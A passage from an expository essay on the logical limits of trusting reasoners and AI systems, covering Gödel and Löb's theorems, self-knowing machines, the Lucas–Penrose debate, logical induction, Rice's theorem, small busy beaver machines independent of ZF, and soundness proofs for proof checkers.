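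Alexander's theorem applies only to someone who has the reasoner's code. Panigrahy and Sharan also assume that A is a program, so that Gödel_program can run it. But someone who can only see A's answers can do something very similar by writing a short script that sends its own text to A over the internet, loops forever if the reply is "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. If A always replies and is accurate, the script stops, and A cannot output that the script stops. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so it seems to apply even to a sealed box with no ordinary computer inside. The owner of a box she rightly trusts may therefore know that the script stops, which the box can't tell her, even if she is far behind it in most of mathematics.

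This may not matter much in practice, since Gödel_program is a question built to defeat one particular system. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still answer a vast number of interesting questions, but they argue that Gödel's and Turing's results also came from worst cases and still revealed limits. They add, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may well face questions about programs that call those same systems. For instance, an engineer might ask an AI system to check software that uses that system. But the proof also requires the software to do the opposite of whatever the system predicts, and engineers have no reason to write ordinary software that way.

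Another objection is that somebody could give A the missing answer. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that the improved system would have its own Gödel_program, so the problem would come back. This is right, and it resembles Good's series of machines, each of which supplies the sentence that the previous one could not prove. But the theorem therefore does not identify any question that *every* accurate system must leave unanswered, because a second system could store the correct answer about the first system's Gödel_program.

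People have limits too, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They claim only that for each accurate, trusted system there are questions that people can solve and the system can't. Unlike Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, they do not claim that people can outdo every machine.

The same is true between people, if a computer can simulate them. Suppose Ann is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, and her colleague Bob trusts her completely. A program simulates Ann as she considers whether that same program always stops, and then it does the opposite of what she claims. If she claims nothing, it stops. Bob can prove that the program stops, but Ann cannot correctly claim that it does. Ann is therefore not a human-level reasoner by the definition above, which requires her to match every person on every question, including questions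 designed to defeat her. No accurate, trusted person whom a computer could simulate would meet that definition.

### The same question in different words

A reasoner must also abstain on some questions other than self-referential ones about halting. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simple arithmetic problem. A patient can have two treatments that deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and she needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time. She should have only the faster treatment, so if a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, she should have the second for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split between the treatments is correct.

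The difficulty comes from how the question gives the rates. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues allow a question to describe a number by a program that prints better and better approximations to it. One program for the number 1 might print 1 every time, while another prints 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Two questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same numbers. An AI reasons consistently, in their sense, if it always replies and never gets one question right but an equivalent one wrong.

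They prove that for some collections of problems like this one, if we choose one description of each problem, some AI answers all the chosen descriptions correctly and never gives a wrong answer to any other. It might run forever on some of the others. But no AI can be right on all the chosen descriptions and also reason consistently. Any AI that tries to answer every description fails on infinitely many of them, even with unlimited time and memory. If it always replies and its answers are at least plausible, these failures are wrong answers, which the paper calls hallucinations.

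A simplified example shows how such a question can work. Let a₁ be exactly 0.5. The program for a₂ prints 0.5 repeatedly while it runs the AI on this very question. If the AI chooses the first treatment alone, the program settles on a number slightly above 0.5, close enough to fit everything it has already printed. The second treatment is then faster, so the AI is wrong. If the AI chooses anything else, the program settles slightly below 0.5, and the AI is wrong again. If the AI never replies, the rates are equal and it has failed to answer an easy question. Bastounis and colleagues also build the questions an AI fails from its own code, and in MATLAB such a question can be written with at most about 3,300 characters more than that code.

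The AI that succeeds on one description per problem is less impressive than it sounds, because only one problem in each collection has more than one correct answer. An AI can memorise the chosen description of that problem and an answer to it. For every other problem, it can read the approximations until it can tell which rate is higher.

The failures may also be harmless. In the example above, the AI recommends the wrong treatment, but the two rates are almost identical, so the patient's total time is almost the same with either treatment. This counts as a failure only because the definition measures the distance between treatment plans rather than the difference in time.

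Bastounis and colleagues argue that human-like intelligence requires consistent reasoning, since people give the same answer to "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?". But recognising that two ordinary phrasings ask the same thing is very different from working out what number a program will eventually settle on, which people can't do reliably either. Bastounis and colleagues grant that people deal with the paradox by admitting they don't know, so their argument gives no reason to think that people have an ability that machines lack.

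### Can something else catch the errors?

An AI that always answers must sometimes be wrong, and so must any program that checks its answers and always reaches a verdict. Bastounis and colleagues prove that such a checker will be wrong infinitely often, even if it is given a correct solution to each problem. Comparing the AI's answer with that solution is not enough, because a problem can have more than one correct answer. Suppose the AI recommends the first treatment and the solution given to the checker is the second. Both are right if the rates are equal, but the AI is wrong if the second rate is higher by even a trillionth. The checker has only the approximations of the rates, so it cannot always tell which case it is in.

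Randomness does not help. If a randomised checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every question in some set, then an ordinary program can be right on all of them with certainty. The program runs the checker on different sequences of coin flips until the sequences leading to one verdict have a total probability above 1/2. No ordinary program is right on the full set of questions, so no randomised checker can be right with probability above 1/2 on every question in it.

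The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every question. A checker could be right 99% of the time on nearly every question and still do no better than a coin flip on a few. Bastounis and colleagues' summary, that an AI cannot be "almost sure" that it is right, is therefore too strong.

An AI's answer may also be correct even though nobody can prove it from the standard axioms. Suppose the program for a₂ prints 0.5 while it searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and settles slightly above 0.5 if it ever finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the two rates are equal and the first treatment is a correct choice. But a proof of this in ZFC would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Bastounis and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they describe as a correct answer that no AI can explain. They use "explain" to mean "prove in ZFC", so somebody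 who already believes that ZFC is consistent could still explain the answer in a sentence.

### When "I don't know" is possible

An AI can avoid all these errors if it is allowed to abstain. Bastounis and colleagues prove that such an AI exists for their problems. It takes a question and a time limit, and outputs either an answer or "I don't know". They prove in ZFC that its answers are always correct. For the treatment problem, it can read the approximations until they show which rate is higher, and give up if the time runs out first. Given enough time, it will answer whenever the rates differ, but if they are equal it will always output "I don't know".

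The time limit is provably necessary. Without one, an AI that answered every question that has a single correct answer and abstained on the rest would have to determine whether the rates are equal, and no program can do that for every description.

A more general theorem in the same paper states when an AI can answer the questions in some set K correctly and abstain on all others. Some program must be able to answer the questions in K correctly. Without a time limit, K must also be decidable. With a time limit, K need only be a set whose members some program can list.

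The time limit makes the requirement much easier to meet, but it makes "I don't know" less informative, because the AI might have answered with another minute.

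## Can a reasoner vouch for itself?

The owner of a reasoner that sometimes abstains might care most about whether the answers it does give are correct, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask the reasoner.

A reasoner's claim to be reliable is weak evidence, because an unreliable reasoner can make the same claim. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a theory with inconsistent axioms proves everything, including the sentence that expresses its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic never proves that sentence about itself. So if a theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

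Vouching for its proofs one statement at a time is just as hard for a reasoner as vouching for all of them at once, even though each claim is more modest. One such claim would be "if I ever prove the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the system proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that it does. At his referee's suggestion, Löb also proved the more general result that if a theory T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

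We write Prov(A) for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves A". The proof below uses three facts about T, which hold when T is PA or a stronger theory with listable axioms.

- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

Now suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A.

1. By Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to "Prov(L) → A".
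2. T can therefore prove that if Prov(L), then Prov(Prov(L) → A). By the rule for combining proofs, if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(A).
3. T also proves that Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)). So T proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
4. By our supposition, T proves Prov(A) → A. So T proves Prov(L) → A.
5. That last sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it proves Prov(L). Together with step 4, this gives a proof of A.

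Löb also gives a version in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. But that is B itself, so B is true, and therefore so is A. Since A could be "the moon is made of cheese", something must be wrong with the everyday notion of truth. In arithmetic, where "provable" replaces "true", the reasoning is valid, so we must give up the premise that T proves Prov(A) → A for every A.

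Gödel's second theorem and Löb's follow from each other, as the LessWrong post *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* explains. If A is "0 = 1", then "if T proves A, then A" amounts to "T is consistent", so by Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Conversely, suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Then T with "not A" added proves that T does not prove A. But T fails to prove A exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T already proves A. The two theorems are so close that *Theory Loeb*, a machine-checked proof, reuses the proofs of Gödel's theorems with "not" replaced by "implies A".

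A consistent theory can therefore prove "if this theory proves A, then A" only when it also proves A. PA can prove this statement when A is 2 + 2 = 4. If PA could prove it for the twin prime conjecture, it could also prove the conjecture itself. If PA is sound, all such statements are true, including those it cannot prove. PA's results can still be used, since once PA has proved A, A is available for further proofs. But PA cannot guarantee in advance that the proofs it has not yet found will have true conclusions.

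Real reasoners rarely satisfy the theorem's conditions. A person who says "everything I believe is true" does not draw every consequence of her beliefs, so we can't conclude that she will end up believing that 0 = 1. But we don't learn much from her saying it, because dishonest people also vouch for themselves.

### Knowing the code or knowing the truthfulness

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that can describe its own proofs. A reasoner that does not know its own program may be unable to describe its proofs, so the theorem may not rule out all self-trust.

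William Reinhardt studied whether a reasoner can vouch for itself in the 1980s, using arithmetic with an added symbol K for "I know that". His idealised reasoner knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) and everything that follows from what it knows. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Everything it knows is true, and for every statement A, it knows "if I know A, then A".

Reinhardt proved that such a reasoner, if it is a machine, cannot know which machine it is. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose the reasoner knows that program e lists exactly the things it knows. Let G be a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to "e never lists G". The reasoner can argue that if e lists G, then it knows G, so G is true, so e never lists G. It concludes that e never lists G, which is equivalent to G, so it knows G. But then e lists G, which makes G false. This is impossible, because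 everything the reasoner knows is true.

The argument uses both kinds of self-knowledge. Knowing its code lets the reasoner infer "I know G" from "e lists G", and knowing that it is truthful lets it then infer "G is true". Timothy Carlson (2000) proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a weaker combination is possible, in which a machine knows that it is truthful and that it is some machine, but not which one. Similarly, you can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one.

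A machine can also know its own code if it gives up knowing that it is truthful. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) constructs such a machine. For each number n, Alexander writes down a list of axioms containing PA, the usual rules for K and the claim "program n lists exactly what I know", and makes all of these known to the machine. The list leaves out only the machine's knowledge that what it knows is true. Some program, which depends on n, lists everything that follows from these axioms. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard theorem about self-reference, supplies an n for which that program is program n itself. The claim about the code is then correct, and so are the other axioms, so the machine is truthful but does not know it.

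Telling the machine that it is truthful would not help. The new axiom would let it know more, so program n would no longer list everything it knows. Reinhardt's argument shows that if we found a new n that did, the resulting machine would not be truthful.

In Carlson's combination, the machine can assure an outsider that it is truthful, but it does so because its truthfulness is one of the principles it starts from. A second machine with the same principle and a false axiom would give the same assurance. The theorem shows that a truthful machine can trust itself without contradiction, but it doesn't give an outsider any more reason to believe the machine's assurance.

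### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel applied this kind of reasoning to people in his 1951 lecture and later in conversations with the logician Hao Wang. In one conversation, which Koellner quotes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Gödel said that the incompleteness theorems do not rule out a theorem-proving computer equivalent to human mathematical intuition, but that if one exists, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. In a statement that Wang published in 1974, Gödel accepted that people might even discover such a machine empirically, although they could not prove that it yields only correct theorems.

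Gödel thought such a machine was very unlikely to exist, but he did not claim to have proved this. He called it a mathematically established fact that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

Suppose that some machine lists exactly the statements that people could in principle prove, and that all of these are true. Then the machine is consistent, but it does not list the statement that it is consistent, so people can't prove that statement either. Nor can they refute it, since it is true and they prove only truths. So if such a machine exists, there is a truth about numbers that people can't prove, even in principle.

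"People" here means an idealised human mind that knows every truth of logic, including truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner finds this starting point implausible but accepts it for the sake of argument. He describes a formal system, EAT, that combines arithmetic with Reinhardt's principles about K and the standard principles about truth. Reinhardt proved the disjunction in this system, so Gödel's description of it as a mathematical fact is fair if one accepts those principles.

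Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can settle every such problem. *On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006) lists the three assumptions Gödel needed to conclude that the mind is not reducible to the brain: that no problem of this kind is beyond us, that the brain is a machine with finitely many parts, and that such machines can do no more than Turing machines. Sieg finds all three open to dispute, which seems right.

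### Lucas and Penrose

Others have claimed to prove the part that Gödel left open. Ernest Nagel and James Newman suggested in 1956 that his theorem counts against the possibility of a machine that matches the brain in mathematics. Lucas developed the claim into the argument described earlier, in which a person sees that a Gödel sentence is true but the machine can't prove it. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

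Koellner argues that Lucas's argument and Penrose's earlier one establish only what Gödel had already noticed, that if people can prove a machine is sound, they can prove something the machine can't. As Penrose puts it, mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This is correct and follows from the principles of EAT. But mathematicians may still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

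To close this gap, Lucas and Penrose would have to know whether each machine proposed as a model of the mind is sound, or at least consistent. Koellner shows how demanding this is by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of the primes, to PA. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain search never finds a counterexample. If it is false, the search finds one, PA can verify this, and the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged theory is consistent, because all its axioms are true. So anyone who knows whether this theory is consistent can determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

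Lucas and Penrose could reply that an idealised mind would eventually settle whether a theory is consistent. But they would need this to hold for *every* theory, and no machine can pick out all the consistent ones, so the reply assumes that the mind is not a machine, which is what they set out to prove.

Besides his worry about programs too complicated to understand, Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to know which one. Reinhardt later showed that EAT stays consistent if we add the claim that some machine matches the idealised mind. By Carlson's theorem, it is also consistent for the mind to know that such a machine exists. So nobody can refute the claim from the principles of EAT alone, and Koellner says those principles seem to cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. Someone defending their argument could look for further principles,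 but would have to state them and explain why we should accept them.

Penrose's 1994 argument tries to work without inspecting the machine. Suppose I am machine F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and it remains sound if we add the statement "I am F" to it. I can therefore see that this enlarged system is consistent. But the enlarged system proves everything I can see on the supposition that I am F, and it can't prove its own consistency. So I am not F, whichever machine F may be.

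The philosopher David Chalmers objected in a 1995 review that the problem is the premise "I know that I am sound", which leads to a contradiction whether or not minds are machines. Reinhardt's argument can be repeated without the program to show this. Let S be the sentence "I do not know S". If I know S, then S is true, since I am sound, and so I do not know it. Therefore I do not know S. But this proves S, so I do know it. The argument never assumes that I am a machine, so the contradiction is no reason to reject that assumption.

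Carlson's machine can know that it is truthful only because its language can't express a sentence like S. EAT attaches K to a sentence the way we attach "not", and this gives no way to build such a sentence. As Koellner notes, Richard Montague and others proved that if K instead applied to the code numbers of sentences, as "provable" does, inconsistency would follow under fairly general conditions.

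Penrose's argument needs a richer language, in which truth applies to sentences about truth. Koellner examines the argument in a sequel and argues that it also fails. On the evidence so far, Chalmers's diagnosis seems right. People have good reason to think they are reliable in mathematics, but Penrose's argument needs something close to a proof that all their mathematical beliefs are true.

### Adding trust one step at a time

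Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) can add a reflection principle to it, which PA can't prove in full. The principle consists of the axiom "if PA proves A, then A" for every sentence A. If PA is sound, every new axiom is true, so the enlarged theory, PA₁, is sound too. PA₁ proves that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, however, PA₁ can't prove its own reflection principle, so she adds that as well and gets PA₂. She can repeat this step to get PA₃ and so on, combine all these theories into PA_ω, and continue from there.

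Alexander reports a similar arrangement for an infinite family of knowing machines. Each machine knows the code of every other and knows that the machines below it are truthful, but none vouches for itself. As with his total endorsement, the order must contain no infinite descending chain.

Adding a reflection principle to a theory preserves soundness but cannot create it. The earlier example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent but unsound. Because this theory contains PA, it proves its own inconsistency, which means it proves the statement "this theory proves 0 = 1". If we add its reflection principle, 0 = 1 follows, and the theory becomes inconsistent. In this case, adding reflection exposes the error, which might look like a useful test.

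Other false axioms lead to no contradiction even when a theory adds its own reflection principle, which says that whatever the theory proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, then adding the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that stays consistent with its own reflection principle. This is because ZFC together with "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, and proves every instance of that reflection principle.

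### What the choice of notation hides

Going past the finite steps requires ordinal notations, since a theory can refer to an infinite stage only through a program that lists the stages before it. In his 1939 paper on systems of logic based on ordinals, Turing proved that every true statement of the form "this search never succeeds" has a proof after only ω+1 steps, if we choose the notation well. The Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes can both be stated in this form, so each has such a proof if it is true.

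Turing's trick also works for Alexander's notations, in which a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. We assign each program p a theory T(p), which consists of PA and, for every program q that p prints, the axiom "T(q) is consistent". We then write a program P that tests Goldbach's conjecture on 4, 6, 8 and so on. After each success, P prints the notation for the next finite number. If it finds a counterexample, it prints its own code.

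1. If the conjecture is true, P prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, so P stands for ω.
2. If the conjecture is false, P eventually prints itself. Then "T(P) is consistent" is an axiom of T(P), so T(P) proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2. So PA proves that if T(P) is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true.
4. If the conjecture is true, a program that prints only P stands for ω+1. Its theory contains the axiom "T(P) is consistent", so it proves the conjecture.

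We learn nothing about prime numbers from this proof, because P is a notation exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who knows that P is a notation already knows the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the theory in step 4 has a false axiom and does not extend trust in PA. The ordinary program for ω, which prints the finite notations without testing anything, stands for the same ordinal as P but gives no such proof.

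Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962. The reflection principle for PA given above deals with one sentence at a time. Feferman used a stronger one that covers all the instances of a formula together, which allows the step from "for every number n, PA proves that n has the property" to "every number has the property". He proved that with this principle *every* true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some infinite stage, again with suitably chosen notations. The theories themselves involve only mechanical steps, but no program can choose the notations, because no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic.

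We could require the reasoner to use only expressions that it has already proved to be ordinal notations. If its starting axioms are sound, those expressions really are notations, but a program can then list everything the reasoner will ever prove, so the incompleteness theorems apply to the whole process. According to Sieg, in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Turing accepted that going beyond a given theory takes non-mechanical steps of intuition. Gödel hoped that the search for larger ordinals or stronger axioms about infinite sets might one day become a systematic procedure that no machine could carry out, though Sieg reports that he admitted this procedure was not yet well defined.

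A reasoner that offers "PA plus ω+1 rounds of self-trust" as grounds for trust has told us very little. We would also need to know which program it used to represent the ordinal, and why we should believe that the program is an ordinal notation.

### Self-trust with probabilities

All these results concern certainty. A reasoner that assigns probabilities can trust itself in a weaker sense, which Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a probability of 70% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover derives consequences of a base theory, such as PA, adding a few each day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from it while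 risking only a limited loss. They prove that for every such theorem prover, some algorithm meets this condition by simulating the traders and setting prices they can't exploit.

A logical inductor over PA comes to trust PA in a limited sense. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for ZFC. A naive reasoner that trusted every theory until a contradiction appeared could do this too. But if an efficient program generates a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to distrust them promptly, even when their shortest contradictions are extremely long.

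The reasoner never becomes certain that PA is consistent for proofs of every length. PA neither proves nor refutes that statement, so the reasoner's probability for it stays strictly between 0 and 1, even after unlimited time.

The self-trust theorem is roughly that the inductor's probability for A, on the condition that it will later consider A more than 95% likely, is at least 95%, even if it now considers A unlikely. This resembles "if I prove A, then A", with confidence in place of proof. An exact version would be false. Let A be the sentence "my probability for A tomorrow will be below 50%". If tomorrow's probability is at least 50%, A is false, so on that condition the inductor should give A a probability near 0, whereas exact self-trust would require at least 50%.

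The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual transition, so the inductor gets only approximate information about whether its later probability is above the threshold. For paradoxical sentences of this kind, its probability settles so close to 50% that no efficient trader can predict which side of 50% it will fall on. Given only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 50%, which is sensible.

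This self-trust is about agreement between the inductor's present and future beliefs, and only the base theory connects those beliefs to the truth. If the base theory is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the inductor becomes practically certain of that falsehood and expects to remain so. The theorems about calibration are also relative to the base theory. For example, if the inductor keeps assigning a probability of about 80% to sentences from a series that the base theory can decide, then in the long run about 80% of those sentences are provable in the base theory, as long as the proportion settles down.

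The guarantees hold only in the limit or for large enough n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this as a drawback, along with poor bounds on how quickly the probabilities improve and the algorithm's inefficient use of resources. The self-trust theorem covers infinite sequences of sentences that an efficient program can write out, and it allows any finite number of bad failures at the start. Someone reading a single answer on day 1,000 can't tell from the theorem whether the failures are over.

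## Can soundness be proved from the code?

A reasoner's assurance about itself may be weak evidence, but someone who has its code can try to prove its soundness from outside. Whether she succeeds depends on how strong a claim she wants to prove, which theory she uses, and how well she understands why the program works.

### Consistency, existence claims and arithmetical truth

Suppose the reasoner lists statements about whole numbers and programs, including the basic facts of arithmetic and every logical consequence of what it lists. At a minimum, she might want to prove that it is consistent. If it is inconsistent, she will find a contradiction by running the program for long enough.

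If a consistent reasoner lists Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. If it were false, the reasoner could verify a counterexample and would then contradict itself, as in the earlier example of the Riemann hypothesis. The same argument applies to any statement that a certain search never succeeds, including the statement that a given program never stops.

A consistent reasoner can still be wrong about what exists. "This program stops" is an existence claim, because it means that there is a step at which the program stops. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example, proves a false claim of this kind, that a program searching PA for a contradiction will stop. For every particular number of steps, it also proves that the program has not stopped yet. No finite collection of these statements is contradictory. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph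 C\*-algebras* (2018) explains how this is possible. The theory allows "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and the program stops after a nonstandard number of steps. A theory is called ω-consistent if it never proves that a number with some property exists while also ruling out 0, 1, 2 and so on individually. This requirement is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

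So she might also want to prove that all the reasoner's existence claims are true. Running the reasoner can't refute this as it can refute consistency. If the reasoner falsely lists "program p stops", p keeps running, and she can't tell whether it would eventually stop. But a proof would let her trust the reasoner when it lists that a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. The reasoner then also lists that the program stops on input 0, on input 1 and so on. Each of these is an existence claim, so if they are all true, the program is well-behaved.

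The reasoner could still be wrong when it lists a program as *not* well-behaved. Let W be a program that takes a number n and looks up the nth proof in PA. If that proof shows that some program stops, W runs that program until it stops. Otherwise W stops at once. If PA is sound, W is well-behaved. If we then add the false axiom "W is not well-behaved" to PA, the enlarged theory's existence claims are all still true.

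1. Suppose the enlarged theory proved a false existence claim E. Then PA with the true axiom "not E" would prove that W is well-behaved, and therefore that every existence claim PA proves is true.
2. Since this theory has "not E" as an axiom, it could conclude that PA does not prove E. But that means PA with "not E" is consistent, so the theory would have proved its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory would be inconsistent. But all its axioms are true, so this is impossible.

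At most, she could ask that everything the reasoner lists about arithmetic be true. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses this in general, because by Tarski's theorem arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. She can state it one sentence at a time, as the reflection principles do, or use a richer theory such as set theory, which can define truth for arithmetic. Once she has the program, she can state the reasoner's consistency in a single sentence of arithmetic, and the truth of all its existence claims in another. These two properties may be all she needs. If she only wants to know which programs never stop, for example, she can rely on a reasoner she has proved consistent.

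### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can determine, for every program, whether it is a sound reasoner, because such a tester would solve the halting problem. For any program p, we could write a reasoner that runs p, lists "0 = 1" if p stops, and lists nothing otherwise. This reasoner is sound exactly when p never stops.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1953. It covers every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which a tester can check by counting.

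Some programs can be proved sound, despite Rice's theorem. For example, a few lines of induction prove the soundness of a program that lists the multiplication table and works out each product by repeated addition. Rice's theorem is about undecidability, and a problem is undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases. For a single program, the question "is it sound?" has one answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, and a proof can show which. People often take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove anything important about what a given program does. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to this when he concludes that "evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable", where an alignment property is a requirement on the system's behaviour.

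The theorem also allows a tester that sometimes gives no answer. Such a tester could search for proofs in ZFC, like the verifier described earlier, and approve a reasoner only after finding a proof that the reasoner is sound. For some sound reasoners, it would search forever. Programmers can avoid this by writing only programs they can prove correct. Nobody designed Alexander's simulated civilisation or a trained neural network with such a proof in mind, so a proof may be much harder to find. Rice's theorem does not show that no proof exists, however.

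### Small programs that need strong assumptions

For any one theory, there are some programs for which it cannot settle whether they stop. Pascal Michel's survey *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009, later revised) describes a machine that lists the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds one stating that the machine itself never stops. If it did stop, ZFC would prove that it never stops and also that it stops, because ZFC can verify any finite run. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does.

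Such a program can be fairly small. People have built some as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape and are always in one of a fixed number of states. With two symbols, each state needs only two rules, one for each symbol the machine might read. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that runs forever, although ZFC cannot prove that it does. Aaronson first announced a version with 7,918 states in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. The same announcement describes a machine with 4,888 states that stops if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so the ZFC machine was less than twice as large.

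Michel explains that a machine listing ZFC's theorems directly would have needed a large number of states. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. According to Michel, Friedman proved that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. But BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* says he has not published a proof, so the claim about this machine depends partly on trusting him.

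Later machines are much smaller. In May 2016, Stefan O'Rear got down to 1,919 states and then 748. Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025, and four new records in eleven days brought the number down to 215 in October 2026. Some of the people involved used ChatGPT to find the machines, and several used Claude to help write formal proofs about them. The 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has only 430 rules. According to BusyBeaverWiki, it goes through all possible proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the difference doesn't matter here, because ZF can prove that a machine never stops whenever ZFC can.

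We can easily turn this machine into a reasoner that runs it, lists "0 = 1" if it stops, and otherwise lists nothing. A person could read every rule in an afternoon, but the reasoner is sound exactly when ZF is consistent, so ZF cannot prove it sound unless ZF is inconsistent. We can therefore infer little from a program's size about how strong an assumption we need to prove it sound. Here the assumption is familiar, since Yedidia and Aaronson suggest that by building modern mathematics on ZFC, mathematicians have in effect assumed that it is consistent.

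Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. If we knew BB(215), we could run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps. If it were still running, it would never stop, and ZF would be consistent. So ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215), unless it is inconsistent or unsound. ZF can prove the value of BB(5), so the smallest n for which it cannot settle BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this n is at most 20. He later wrote, in a comment under his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, that he should probably lower his guess.

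### Proving a proof checker sound

HOL Light is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step with a kernel of about 400 lines. In 2006 its developer, John Harrison, used HOL Light to prove that a detailed model of this kernel is sound. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent HOL Light can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that its full logic is sound. Harrison therefore proved two closely related results. HOL Light's logic includes an axiom that an infinite set exists, and he used the full logic to prove that the logic without this axiom is sound. He then added an axiom that supplies a much larger infinite set, and used this stronger logic to prove that the full logic is sound.

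These proofs can't reassure anyone who doubts HOL Light's axioms, because the result about the full logic relies on all of those axioms and one more. Relying on a soundness proof means trusting the theory used to prove it, and for a reasoner as strong as HOL Light, that theory has to include an assumption the reasoner can't prove.

The proofs help much more with doubts about the programming. If the kernel had a faulty rule for substituting one variable for another, which let it derive falsehoods, Harrison's proof would have failed at that rule, however strong his extra axiom was, as long as the stronger logic was consistent. But the proof is about a model of the kernel, so readers must still trust that the real program matches the model and that the compiler and processor work properly. HOL Light also checked the proof with its own kernel, and a bad enough fault there might let a false proof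 through, so a check by a different program would be useful.

It can also be enough to trust only part of a theory. The proof about BB(5) was written for Rocq, another proof assistant. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a proof that Rocq accepts does not by itself show that ZF can prove the result. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, this proof uses only methods that would also work in ZF, so someone who trusts ZF but doubts the rest of Rocq's logic can still accept it.

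### Compact proofs about trained networks

Programmers know what each part of a proof assistant is for because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the numbers in a trained network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithm those numbers implement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, hopes to use this understanding to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives this as ARC's reason for supporting work on "compact proofs", short proofs that a network is accurate.

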